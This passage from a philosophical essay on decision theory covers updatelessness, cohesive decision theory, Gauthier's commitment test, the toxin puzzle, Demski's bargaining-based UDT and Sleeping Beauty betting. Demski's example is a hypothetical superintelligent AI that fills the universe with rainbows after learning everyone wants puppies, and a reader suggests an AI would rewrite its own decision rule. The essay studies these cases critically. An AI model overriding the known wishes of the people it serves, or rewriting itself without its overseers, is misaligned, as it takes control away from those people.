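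where the sum runs over all w. The agent finds a policy that maximises this quantity and performs the act that the policy assigns to its present situation. Meacham stresses that it needs no willpower or foresight for this, and need never have made a plan. Like the updateless agent with the urn, it still acts on what it has learned, since a policy in his sense takes the agent's current credences into account when it assigns an act.

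The colon in ic(w : π) can be read in two ways. In the evidential version, ic(w : π) is the initial probability of w conditional on the agent's following π. In the causal version, the agent moves the probability of each world to the world that would have come about if it had followed π. The betting agent backs the Yankees under both versions. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor finished its work before the agent existed, the agent takes one box under the evidential version and both under the causal version.

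Cohesive decision theory is very close to updateless decision theory, as Wei Dai has said. In an online discussion, he agreed with a participant's suggestion that its causal version is in effect updateless CDT and its evidential version updateless EDT. He added that it lacks one element of his own theory, in which the agent regards itself as an algorithm that may also be running elsewhere, for instance inside a predictor. Dai also guessed that philosophers would resist both theories because their verdicts look wrong to people who care about how things go for themselves, here and now, and not only about what the world as a whole is like.

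Cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop taking pieces of apple but doesn't require it. She has no best policy, because for every policy there is a better one. At piece twenty-one she may follow "take the first twenty" and refuse, or follow "take the first thirty" and accept. If she accepts, she may switch to "take the first forty" at piece thirty-one. If she keeps switching policies this way, each of her acts belongs to some nearly optimal policy, but she still loses the Garden. The theory never forces her to lose it, which is all that Meacham needs against the Binding Principle.

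The formula also ties the agent to its initial utilities. Suppose an agent first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later comes to care only about money. By the formula it should go on promoting happiness, a goal it no longer has. Meacham's second version uses the agent's current utilities, u. And since an agent may not know what its initial credences were, the second version averages over the candidates, weighting each candidate icₖ by the agent's current credence cr that it is the right one:

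CoEU₂(π) = Σₖ cr(icₖ) Σ icₖ(w : π) · u(w).

Suppose that after the coin lands tails in the gold-coin game, the agent is 90% sure that it initially gave heads a probability of one half, and 10% sure that it was initially certain of tails. Then paying is worth 0.9 × $4,950 − 0.1 × $100 = $4,445. The calculation does not use the agent's present certainty that the coin landed tails, because current credences matter only for what they imply about initial ones. The rule still depends only on current credences, current utilities and available acts, so it belongs to the class of rules to which Meacham limited the Binding Principle.

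A third version extends the idea from one agent at different times to different agents. Let γ assign a policy to every possible agent, and let the candidates oupₖ be hypotheses about the credences that anyone at all ought to have in the absence of evidence. Then

GCoEU(γ) = Σₖ cr(oupₖ) Σ oupₖ(w : γ) · u(w),

and each agent does what the best γ assigns to it. This would help Eve's advisers, who could now aim at an assignment on which twenty of them say yes and the rest say no (though, like Eve, they have no best assignment to settle on). It helps them because they want the same thing. The formula uses the utilities of whoever is applying it, and two selfish strangers in a prisoner's dilemma will each put first the assignment on which the other cooperates and they themselves defect. So both defect, as before.

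### Which credences count as initial

Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences", and the threshold between prior and evidence differs among them. On the most literal reading, these are the first credences the agent actually had, so its starting beliefs all belong to the prior and make up K in the general rule for partial updatelessness. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because he sees no reason to favor an agent's first credences over, say, its last. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. K is then empty, and everything the agent has ever believed on the basis of evidence is excluded from the prior. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him a third reading, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The threshold then depends on how much the ideal subject knows about that situation.

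Choosing between an agent's first actual credences and its ur-priors can reverse a verdict. Meacham mentions, for a different purpose, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. Suppose an agent comes into existence certain that the million is there, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent's first actual credences count, it compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both. If ur-priors count, it compares policies as an updateless agent does before the transparent boxes, and takes one. An ideal subject takes both if it starts out with the same information, and one if it doesn't. On the literal reading, then, the agent's knowledge of the million determines its choice if it had that knowledge from the beginning, but is ignored in the comparison of policies if it learned of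 the million a second later. This difference is hard to defend, which is a better reason for preferring ur-priors than the one Meacham gives.

Ur-priors have their own drawback, since the agent has to weigh situations it knows it isn't in. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, which he uses against cohesive decision theory, among others. As in Newcomb's original problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, but the demon has put a million in the opaque box only if it worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge, so those who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

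Schwarz sees no reason to think either situation more far-fetched than the other. With infallible predictors, an agent who takes one box in the original problem gains $999,000 if it meets that problem and gives up $1,000,000 if it meets the Revenge. Taking one box is therefore the better policy only if the ur-prior makes the original problem more than about 1.001 times as likely as the Revenge. If the two are equally likely, an evidential cohesive agent ought to take both boxes even when it knows that it is facing Newcomb's original problem. One of Schwarz's readers objected that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while demons who do the reverse are rare. That may be true, but we learned it from experience, and an agent with an empty K can't use it to compare policies. An agent that keeps its knowledge of which problem it is facing takes one box without having to settle the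 odds, but it is then only partially updateless.

### Why obey old credences?

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its initial credences when it has better ones now. He replies that this complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means "maximises expected utility in the standard way", the critic has assumed that standard decision theory is right. If it means "what cohesive decision theory prescribes", an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable given its current credences. If the critic is instead asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory, Meacham answers that we should believe it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

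The first half of this reply works equally well for rules nobody would accept. Suppose someone held that people should follow whatever policy looked best by the credences they had on their tenth birthday. If a critic asked why people should obey those credences, the defender could give Meacham's answer word for word. The reply shows that the critic has no quick refutation, but the theory still has to be judged by its verdicts.

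The consequences of being cohesive are mixed, as Meacham acknowledges. Cohesive agents keep their money in the baseball case and need not lose the Garden. But he lists two consequences as counterintuitive. One is that, in the evidential versions, an agent takes only the box with the million in it, even though she can see the $1,000 beside it. The other concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that if she goes, she will probably drink. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −100. She puts the chance of drinking at 80%. A standard agent compares 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78 with 0 and stays at home. A cohesive agent goes, because she evaluates "go and don't drink" at its full value of 10.

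The second consequence seems more damaging, because no predictor is involved and most people know someone like this. The mistake also has a different origin, since the cohesive agent at the door of the bar sets aside evidence about what it is going to do, whereas in front of the boxes it sets aside evidence about what has already happened. The formula gives the value of *following* a policy, and people often have good reason to doubt that they will follow the one they pick.

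Others have tried to justify the authority of the old credences without relying on verdicts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the matter as cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT that also does not condition on what the agent observes, and argues that this becomes a virtue when the agent has to give reliable assurances. Both ideas fit the hitchhiker, whose past self has a stake in the bargain and whose driver wants an assurance. They fit counterfactual mugging badly, because nobody asked the agent for an assurance before the coin landed, and its past self hadn't heard of the game and so had no project for it to cooperate with.

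### Earlier plans and earlier selves

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, avoids this difficulty by requiring less. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. McClennen contrasts this agent with a "sophisticated" one, which foresees what it will want later and chooses now with that in mind. He points out that the sophisticated agent will sometimes pay a middleman to do what it could have done for free by keeping to its own plan. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman hold views related to McClennen's about when a rational agent sticks to its plans.

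A resolute Eve who plans to take twenty pieces refuses the twenty-first. She is better protected than a cohesive Eve, because her plan picks out one of the infinitely many good policies and she can't drift from twenty pieces to thirty. Meacham notes that views like McClennen's *oblige* her to stop once she has planned to, whereas his own only permits it.

But a resolute agent must actually have made the plan. The agent in counterfactual mugging made no earlier plan, so resolute choice gives it no reason to pay. A cohesive agent pays, because it considers only what it would have planned. Resolute choice is more permissive in another respect: it requires the agent's preferences among plans to remain stable, but doesn't require the agent to rank them by expected utility under its initial credences. On the reading in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the plan must also be defensible both at the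 time of planning and at the time of choice, because coordination over time saves resources that the agent values at both times. After tails, paying $100 for nothing is not defensible at the time of choice, even if the agent had planned to pay.

Defenders of time-slice rationality deny that even an actual plan has authority of its own. The view, which Builes takes from Brian Hedden in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, consists of two theses. Synchronicity is the claim that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. Impartiality is the claim that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Part of the motivation is that questions of personal identity become very hard to answer in cases of teletransportation or brain division, and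 it would be odd if we had to answer them before we could know what to believe. One difficulty for the view, which *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* grants, is that someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back at a loss certainly seems to have gone wrong, though it is not obvious that they did so at any single moment.

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses this view to argue against updatelessness. You before seeing the transparent boxes and you after seeing them are two decision-makers who share values but not evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one, it should, and then no special decision theory is needed. If it can only form an intention, the later one is no more obliged to carry that out than strangers are to obey a norm you have announced. Joe Carlsmith has asked why a hitchhiker who would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm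 if he doesn't pay shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who finds you safe in the city, doesn't burn $5 when a frail and harmless driver demands it. She wants you alive as much as you do, but burning the money now does nothing for you.

How much of this applies to cohesive decision theory depends on the version. The original formula violates Synchronicity if initial credences are the agent's first actual ones, because it then makes the agent's present duties depend on its past attitudes. The second version avoids this by using only the agent's current beliefs about its initial credences, but it violates Impartiality because it still gives the agent's own past a role that no one else's has. The global version with objective ur-priors violates neither principle, since nobody need ever have held an ur-prior and the formula treats the agent's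 other time-slices just like other people. A time-slicer also cannot object to evidence-free priors as such, since Builes uses a rational prior to say what an agent should now believe.

So the appeal to separate selves does not settle the matter. DiGiovanni's remaining argument is that an agent who can see the million does better by its own standards if it takes both boxes, even if a different policy wins from the perspective of someone who cannot see the money. DiGiovanni adds that where no earlier self existed to make the commitment, an agent who honours it is not receiving the benefit of any earlier deal. This objection is strongest against ur-priors, the reading Meacham prefers, because they are not the credences of any particular agent.

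## Keeping a plan only while it beats having had no plan

Under both the updateless rule and cohesive decision theory, it doesn't matter whether an agent has already benefited from its policy. The hitchhiker has benefited once he reaches the city, while the loser of Nesov's coin toss has not. David Gauthier came to think this difference decisive. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so still leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan.

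### Gauthier's test

Gauthier starts with two farmers, one whose crops ripen next week and one whose crops ripen the week after. Both do better if they harvest together, but the second farmer will help only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his neighbour has helped him, helping in return would only leave him worse off. If he always picks the act with the best consequences from that moment on, he won't do it. He knows this about himself, so he cannot sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone.

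Gauthier concludes that the farmer deliberates in the wrong way. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, and he counts the promises it lets one make among its effects. MacIntosh (2022) takes Gauthier to mean by "well" only that things are more as the agent wants them to be.

An agent facing a choice first checks whether it has committed itself, which means that it has done something it could not have done while intending one of the acts now open to it. A sincere promise is the standard example. If the agent has made no commitment, it takes the act with the best prospects from now on. If it has made one, it estimates two quantities:

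- V(keep | e), how well its life as a whole goes if it takes the best act compatible with the commitment
- V(none | e), how well its life would have gone if it had never committed itself

If V(keep | e) is at least as high as V(none | e), the agent keeps the commitment. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent does whatever is best now.

The agent uses everything it knows when it acts to make both estimates. It differs from an ordinary updating agent only because it also counts what the commitment has already brought it.

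Under this rule, an agent keeps a commitment as long as it is better than having made none, even if a better one was available. Suppose a buyer sincerely offers $100 for something worth $100 to him, and later realises that the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay, because nobody would deal with him if they knew that he backed out of any offer he came to think too generous. But suppose a woman promises to meet an acquaintance "come what may", forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She may break her promise, because she would have done better to make none.

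### The test on four cases

The hitchhiker has sincerely told the driver that he will pay. He does pay, because keeping his promise costs him $100, while without the promise he would have died in the desert, a loss of $1,000,000 on the earlier figures.

Next, suppose an agent hears about the transparent boxes in advance and, before an infallible predictor examines it, resolves to take only one. It now sees the million, which it will get if it keeps the resolution. Without the resolution, it would have been disposed to take both boxes and would have found only $1,000. The agent does better by keeping the resolution than it would have done without one, so it leaves the extra $1,000 behind. An agent that first hears of the game while looking at the full box has made no resolution, so it takes both by the test as Gauthier states it. Parfit (2001) gives a broader version of Gauthier's view, on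 which it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. An agent that became disposed to take one box long ago can appeal to this version, even if it never thought about boxes.

In Gauthier's example of a threat, another pair of farmers share the upkeep of a lane. Suppose sharing costs each of them $200 a year, the first farmer could keep the lane open alone for $400, and losing it would cost each of them $1,000. The neighbour plans to stop contributing because he expects the first farmer to do the work anyway. The first farmer sincerely threatens to let the lane go to ruin, but the neighbour stops contributing regardless. Carrying out the threat would now cost the first farmer $1,000, whereas if he had made no threat, he would have kept the lane open alone for $400, so he drops the threat and repairs the lane.

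In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent resolved before the toss to pay on tails. If the coin lands tails, keeping the resolution would leave the agent $100 worse off than if it had never made one, so it refuses to pay. It also refuses in Nesov's story, where it never made a resolution.

The test therefore separates the hitchhiker and the full box from the failed threat and the lost mugging, as long as the agent had a plan or a suitable disposition. By the prior, refusing the mugging costs $4,950 in expectation. The agent bears this loss in practice too, because Omega can foresee the refusal and pays nothing on heads. The failed threat has the same structure. If the first farmer thought his threat had a 90% chance of working, a sincere threat was worth 0.9 × (−$200) + 0.1 × (−$1,000) = −$280, compared with −$400 for making no threat. A rational farmer who knows that he would back down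 cannot make a sincere threat, so he gets −$400.

Gauthier recognises that honest promises can fail in this way too. In a variant of the harvest story, mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him. But if mutual help turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so under the test he breaks it. He can therefore sincerely promise only to help if mutual help turns out to be worth 8. The neighbour values that promise at 0.8 × 10 = 8 and harvesting alone at 9, so he stays at home, and the first farmer gets 5.

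### Why a bad result should release the agent

Gauthier had earlier held that an agent should honour a commitment if it still judges that the commitment was rational to make, given what it knew at the time. On that view the farmer lets the lane go to ruin, and Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence on similar grounds. In an example of Parfit's, another person keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make you his slave, so you have acquired a disposition to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational to ignore the threat even though you know he will carry it out.

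Gauthier changed his mind because of what an agent learns when a threat fails. The agent knew beforehand that the threat might fail, but now it knows that making the threat was a mistake, in the sense that it left the agent worse off. An agent that carries out the threat anyway disregards this knowledge. A hitchhiker who reaches the city learns nothing like this, because his promise worked as he hoped.

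This explains why the agent wants to be released, but less clearly why it should be released. The first farmer allowed for failure when he valued his threat at −$280, and the agent in the mugging allowed for tails when it valued paying at $4,950. One possible repair is to count a chance of a benefit as a benefit, so that the losing agent did receive one, an even chance of $10,000. The lost mugging then passes the test, but so does any threat with good enough odds, however ruinous it is to carry out. Gauthier revised his view to avoid that result.

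Gauthier's own repair is to apply the test to general policies as well as to single commitments. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation can lose money even after counting its effect on the firm's reputation, but the firm should still retaliate if the policy as a whole has left it better off than having no such policy. Gauthier does, however, exclude *apocalyptic* threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made them if carried out. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for that, so a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat even when the odds favour it, whereas the updateless rule would allow it.

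Once policies count, however, the verdict on the mugging depends on the agent's history. Suppose two agents have the same prior, the same offer, and the same policy of paying Omega, who tosses a fresh coin each time. One won $10,000 last year and has now lost. Paying leaves it $9,900 ahead, so it pays. The other lost on its first toss, and Omega will not return, so it refuses. An agent could also describe its policy more broadly, as keeping every commitment that looked good when it was made. If that policy once got it out of the desert, it can lose almost ten thousand muggings before the policy has cost more than it brought in. Gauthier says little about how to decide which policy an act belongs to, though how much an agent may have to give up depends heavily on this.

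### The toxin puzzle and Bratman's condition

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a bargain in which the reward depends only on an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning. You may then change your mind and keep the money. The contract forbids using hypnosis, side bets or hired killers to create the intention.

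Kavka thinks you will find this extremely hard or impossible. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, and by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit you, and the same is true of beliefs.

Gauthier thinks you should drink. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Keeping the plan leaves you $990,000 ahead of where you would be without it, so the plan passes his test. You know at midnight that it will pass, so you can form the intention. He adds that if the contract allowed it, most people would spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube timed to release the toxin into their mouths, to earn the million. Making up one's mind to drink achieves the same result with less trouble. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's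 Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects the step from a rational intention to a rational act. The couch example doesn't supply that step, because someone strapped down has nothing left to decide in the afternoon.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, disagrees with Gauthier about the puzzle. His alternative is a no-regret condition, which he developed in the 1990s and which appears in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009). Roughly, you should stick to a plan you now feel like dropping if, once it is over, you would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given up. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) calls this standpoint "twice-future" because it belongs to a later self, who looks back on both the self that made the plan and the self that carried it out.

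According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman wanted to avoid the extremes of resolute choice, which makes it too hard to respond to a new ranking of one's options, and sophisticated choice, which cannot explain why one should ever resist the current ranking. The condition works well for temptation. If you have resolved to drink one glass of wine at dinner and now want a second, you will probably be glad tomorrow that you stopped at one.

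In the toxin case, Bratman's condition and Gauthier's test give opposite answers. By the evening, the million is in your account whether or not you drank, so you would regret drinking, which made you ill for a day and gained you nothing further, but you would not regret abstaining. Bratman's condition compares the $990,000 from drinking with the $1,000,000 you could have had by changing your mind, while Gauthier's test compares it with the $0 you would have had with no plan. The same difference arises for the hitchhiker, who will not regret keeping his $100 unless he feels that he has wronged the driver, and for the agent in front of the full box. Bratman's condition therefore supports refusing or taking both boxes in all four cases, just as an updating agent would. It protects plans against temporary changes in what one wants, whereas predictor cases depend on what one has learned.

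Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, tests for a different kind of regret, asking whether you would later wonder how you could have trusted your intention. This test could count against someone who planned all along to change their mind about drinking the toxin, but that person never had the intention the billionaire is paying for.

### Gains for everyone and gains for some

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, draws a distinction much like Gauthier's, but his doesn't require the agent to have made a plan. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates "all-upside" cases, in which the agent itself gains by reasoning from an earlier point of view, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which the gain goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

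His mixed-upside example is counterfactual mugging. His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn the prediction before choosing. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but it can prove things about it. If the agent runs the prediction first, treats it as fixed and takes both boxes, the predictor can work this out and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides to take one box without first using the prediction gets $1,000,000.

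Demski does not discuss the hitchhiker or the full box, and they fit his first description badly, because an agent that can see the million expects to do better by taking both boxes. A reader raised a similar point about Demski's own example, Agent Simulates Predictor. The reader argued that the gain goes to a different possible self in both types, but that in counterfactual mugging the agent exists whatever it does, while in Agent Simulates Predictor a different act can mean that the agent's present situation never arises. Demski largely agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. Both kinds of commitment rule out some possible worlds, but an all-upside commitment is certain to be an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. By this version, the hitchhiker and the full box are all-upside, at least with perfect predictors.

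With an imperfect predictor, a policy of paying is not better in every case. If the driver misreads one passenger in a hundred, the policy does worse in the 1% of cases where she leaves an honest passenger to die but would have given a dishonest one a free ride. Gauthier's test avoids this difficulty because an agent applies it only when a plan demands something, and a passenger left in the desert is never asked for the $100.

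Some commitments leave an agent better off however a coin lands. In the earlier game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and rewards the agent if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updating agent refuses and gets nothing, while an agent with a policy of always paying gains $9,900 either way. An agent that had adopted this policy would keep it by Gauthier's test, so the test does not exclude a policy merely because its rewards depend on what the agent would have done in another branch.

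Demski thinks a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without requiring the agent to pay in mixed-upside ones, and he suggests using a separate method for each. A reader objected that reflective consistency, meaning that an agent has no reason to want to replace its own decision rule, requires paying in both. If an agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility is offered the chance today to become one that pays in tomorrow's mugging, it will accept, because the change is worth $4,950. The reader argued that an AI that refused to pay in lost muggings would soon rewrite itself, so there is no point in studying theories under which agents refuse.

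Demski replied that the full demand may be impossible to meet under mathematical uncertainty. As with Soto's digit of pi, the agent has to know some arithmetic but not the answer. If the mugging depends on whether some very large number is prime, it is not obvious when the agent should stop using primality tests. All-upside commitments are easier because they are good however the probabilities shift as the agent thinks. He concluded that a good theory may have to either give up reflective consistency or achieve it without requiring the agent to pay in every mixed-upside case.

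The reader's argument is strong when an agent can foresee the mugging. In that case it counts against Gauthier, whose agent would have every reason to bind itself before the coin toss. The argument doesn't apply directly to Nesov's agent, which never receives the offer to rewrite itself.

### Bargaining between branches

One can also think of a policy as a deal between branches. If they cannot agree, each does what an updating agent would do there. This is a figure of speech, since only one branch is real and nothing passes between them, but it makes the objection to the mugging precise. Without a deal, heads and tails both get $0. Under a deal to pay, heads gets $10,000 and tails loses $100. Heads cannot compensate tails, so tails has no reason to join. In the game where Omega asks on both sides, each branch gains $9,900, so both would join.

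The economist John Nash proposed a way of choosing among possible deals. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, each party first identifies its fallback, the best outcome it could get on its own. The parties then choose the deal with the highest product of gains over their fallbacks. Using a product favours deals in which everyone gains something, because a single gain of zero makes the whole product zero.

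Demski uses this in *Geometric UDT* (2025), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. He had earlier worried, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), about an agent that keeps paying for ever on a single coin toss. His proposal divides the prior into hypotheses and treats each as a party to the bargain. Write EUᵢ(π) for the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis i is true, and b for the policy an updating agent would follow. The agent chooses the π that maximises

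∏ᵢ (EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(b)).

A reader noticed that multiplying two losses gives a positive number, so the agent must also reject any policy that gives some hypothesis less than its fallback.

In Demski's main example, the builders of a superintelligent AI know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. The AI will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, the best policy, judged by the prior, is to find out what they want and make it. This has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

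The answer changes if people's values are what Demski calls "nosy", meaning that people who value rainbows want them just as much in the universe that might have been, and people who value puppies want puppies there too. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making what people want is still worth 95, so an updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that everyone alive wants puppies.

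The bargaining rule prevents this. The fallback is for each AI to make what the people in its own universe want, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Replacing puppies with rainbows in either universe raises one hypothesis's payoff and lowers the other's, so no deal improves on the fallback for both. The AI therefore makes puppies for people who want puppies. This lowers expected value under the prior by 5, just as refusing the mugging lowers it by $4,950.

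Trade becomes possible if each universe is better at producing the other's goods. Suppose the puppy universe could produce rainbows worth 150 instead of puppies, and the rainbow universe could produce puppies worth 150 instead of rainbows. If they swap, the rainbow hypothesis gains 50 and the puppy hypothesis gains 60. The product of these gains is 3,000, the highest available, so each AI makes what the people of the other universe want.

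Demski observes that a policy chosen in this way also maximises expected utility under some prior, which he calls a "fair" prior, though it is usually not the agent's actual one. In the original nosy case, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 (about 47%), at which all the policies have the same expected utility. An agent that refuses the mugging as a result of bargaining acts as though a fair coin had at most a 1/101 chance of landing heads.

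A reader of *Geometric UDT* thought the updateless AI was right. He argued that if both sets of values are nosy, it makes no difference which universe the AI is in, and it should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski accepted this for someone whose values are evenly split between the two sets. But he replied that for someone who has definite values and doesn't know which, the bargaining rule is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be. His own figures support only a weaker claim, that the rule guarantees nobody does worse than under updating. People who turn out to value rainbows would get 100 under the bargain, but 200 from an updateless AI.

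This guarantee sets a definite limit on sacrifice and is better justified than a dollar cap, but its effect depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses the mugging, because paying loses $100 under tails. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average under it, and the agent pays. Adding a hypothesis that the coin has tails on both sides, with a probability of one in a million, makes the agent refuse again. Demski suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight, which stops a hypothesis from gaining influence merely by being split into identical parts. However, even the least probable hypothesis can still block a policy that leaves the agent worse off under it.

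The veto can also block harmless improvements. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, one of them can gain only if the other loses. Every acceptable policy then has a product of zero, so the rule ranks a policy that helps all the other hypotheses no higher than the fallback. Demski tentatively proposes requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values. The agent would then have to decide which hypotheses it may overrule, and in a lost mugging it would have to decide whether it may overrule tails.

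## Updating on facts about the world but not on one's own place in it

The result of a coin toss is a fact about the world. An agent could know every fact about the world and still lack *self-locating information*, which is information about who, where or when it is, just as a traveller with a perfect map can be lost. An agent that fixes K by subject matter can leave out self-locating information and keep the facts about the world.

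People who favour this approach worry that expected-utility calculations go wrong when several copies of an agent, or several stages of one agent, face the same decision and cannot tell which one they are. They need not think that an agent should give any weight to branches that never happened.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example comes from a 2000 paper by Elga. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening seems the same to her, and she knows the whole arrangement. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

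Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so waking up tells her nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states the general assumption behind each answer. Halfers use the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist (or from some "reference class" of them). Thirders use the self-indication assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who might exist.

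DiGiovanni writes the rules out in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, n(w) the number of observers in it, and n(x, w) the number of those who have exactly the evidence x. An agent with evidence x gives each world a weight, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

- self-indication: P(w) · n(x, w)
- self-sampling, with all observers in the reference class: P(w) · n(x, w) / n(w)
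- no self-locating information: P(w) if n(x, w) is above zero, and otherwise 0

The last rule, the partially updateless one, takes K to be the fact that somebody has evidence x. This rules out the worlds where nobody has x and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, however many observers with x they contain. In Sleeping Beauty it rules out nothing, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Telling Beauty that it is Monday doesn't change this, since she wakes on Monday either way. The same news moves a thirder from 1/3 to 1/2 and a self-sampler from 1/2 to 2/3. If the experimenters instead tell Beauty that it is Tuesday, she rules out heads, because she wakes on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails.

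Suppose that at each awakening Beauty may take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. On tails she gets the offer twice, and she makes the same choice both times because she has the same evidence. From Sunday's perspective, the expected value of a policy of accepting is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50.

A thirder who uses EDT accepts the bet. She treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other tails awakening, so she counts $2 in winnings for tails, and she also gives tails a probability of 2/3. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33. This calculation counts the extra awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the winnings.

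| Agent | Probability of tails | Winnings counted on tails | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, EDT | 2/3 | $2 | +$0.33 |
| Thirder, CDT | 2/3 | $1 | −$0.33 |
| Halfer, EDT | 1/2 | $2 | −$0.50 |
| Halfer, CDT | 1/2 | $1 | −$1.00 |

The halfer who uses CDT gets this bet right by luck. She counts the extra awakening nowhere, so she would also refuse a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads, which is worth +$0.50 from Sunday's standpoint. The two agents in the middle rows count it exactly once. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out the general reason, which he takes from Rachael Briggs. Let N(w) be the number of awakenings in world w and X(w) what the bet pays there each time. A halfer with EDT accepts if

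Σ P(w) · N(w) · X(w) > 0,

because she takes her choice to settle N(w) bets at once. A thirder with CDT accepts on the same condition, because N(w) enters through her probabilities. For a thirder with EDT, N(w) appears squared. Not everyone thinks that these pairings settle what Beauty should believe. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Shaw designed a more complex game in which, he argues, thirders choose wrongly and halfers rightly under either decision theory.

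### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano found the same mistake in a case with no memory loss. An agent assigns a mathematical statement X a probability of 1/2. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then reports that X is true, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. A simple calculation puts the bet's expected value at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

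But suppose that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator and the same offer, and that the agent cares about the total winnings of all of them. The copies whose calculators reported "true" all decide alike. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and by accepting they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, there are 0.01N of them, and they lose $10N. An EDT agent that has raised its probability for X to 99% therefore values accepting at

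0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.88N.

The agent accepts the bet, and would keep accepting at worse odds until it had to risk $9,801 to gain $1, which would be fair odds for someone who was 99.99% sure.

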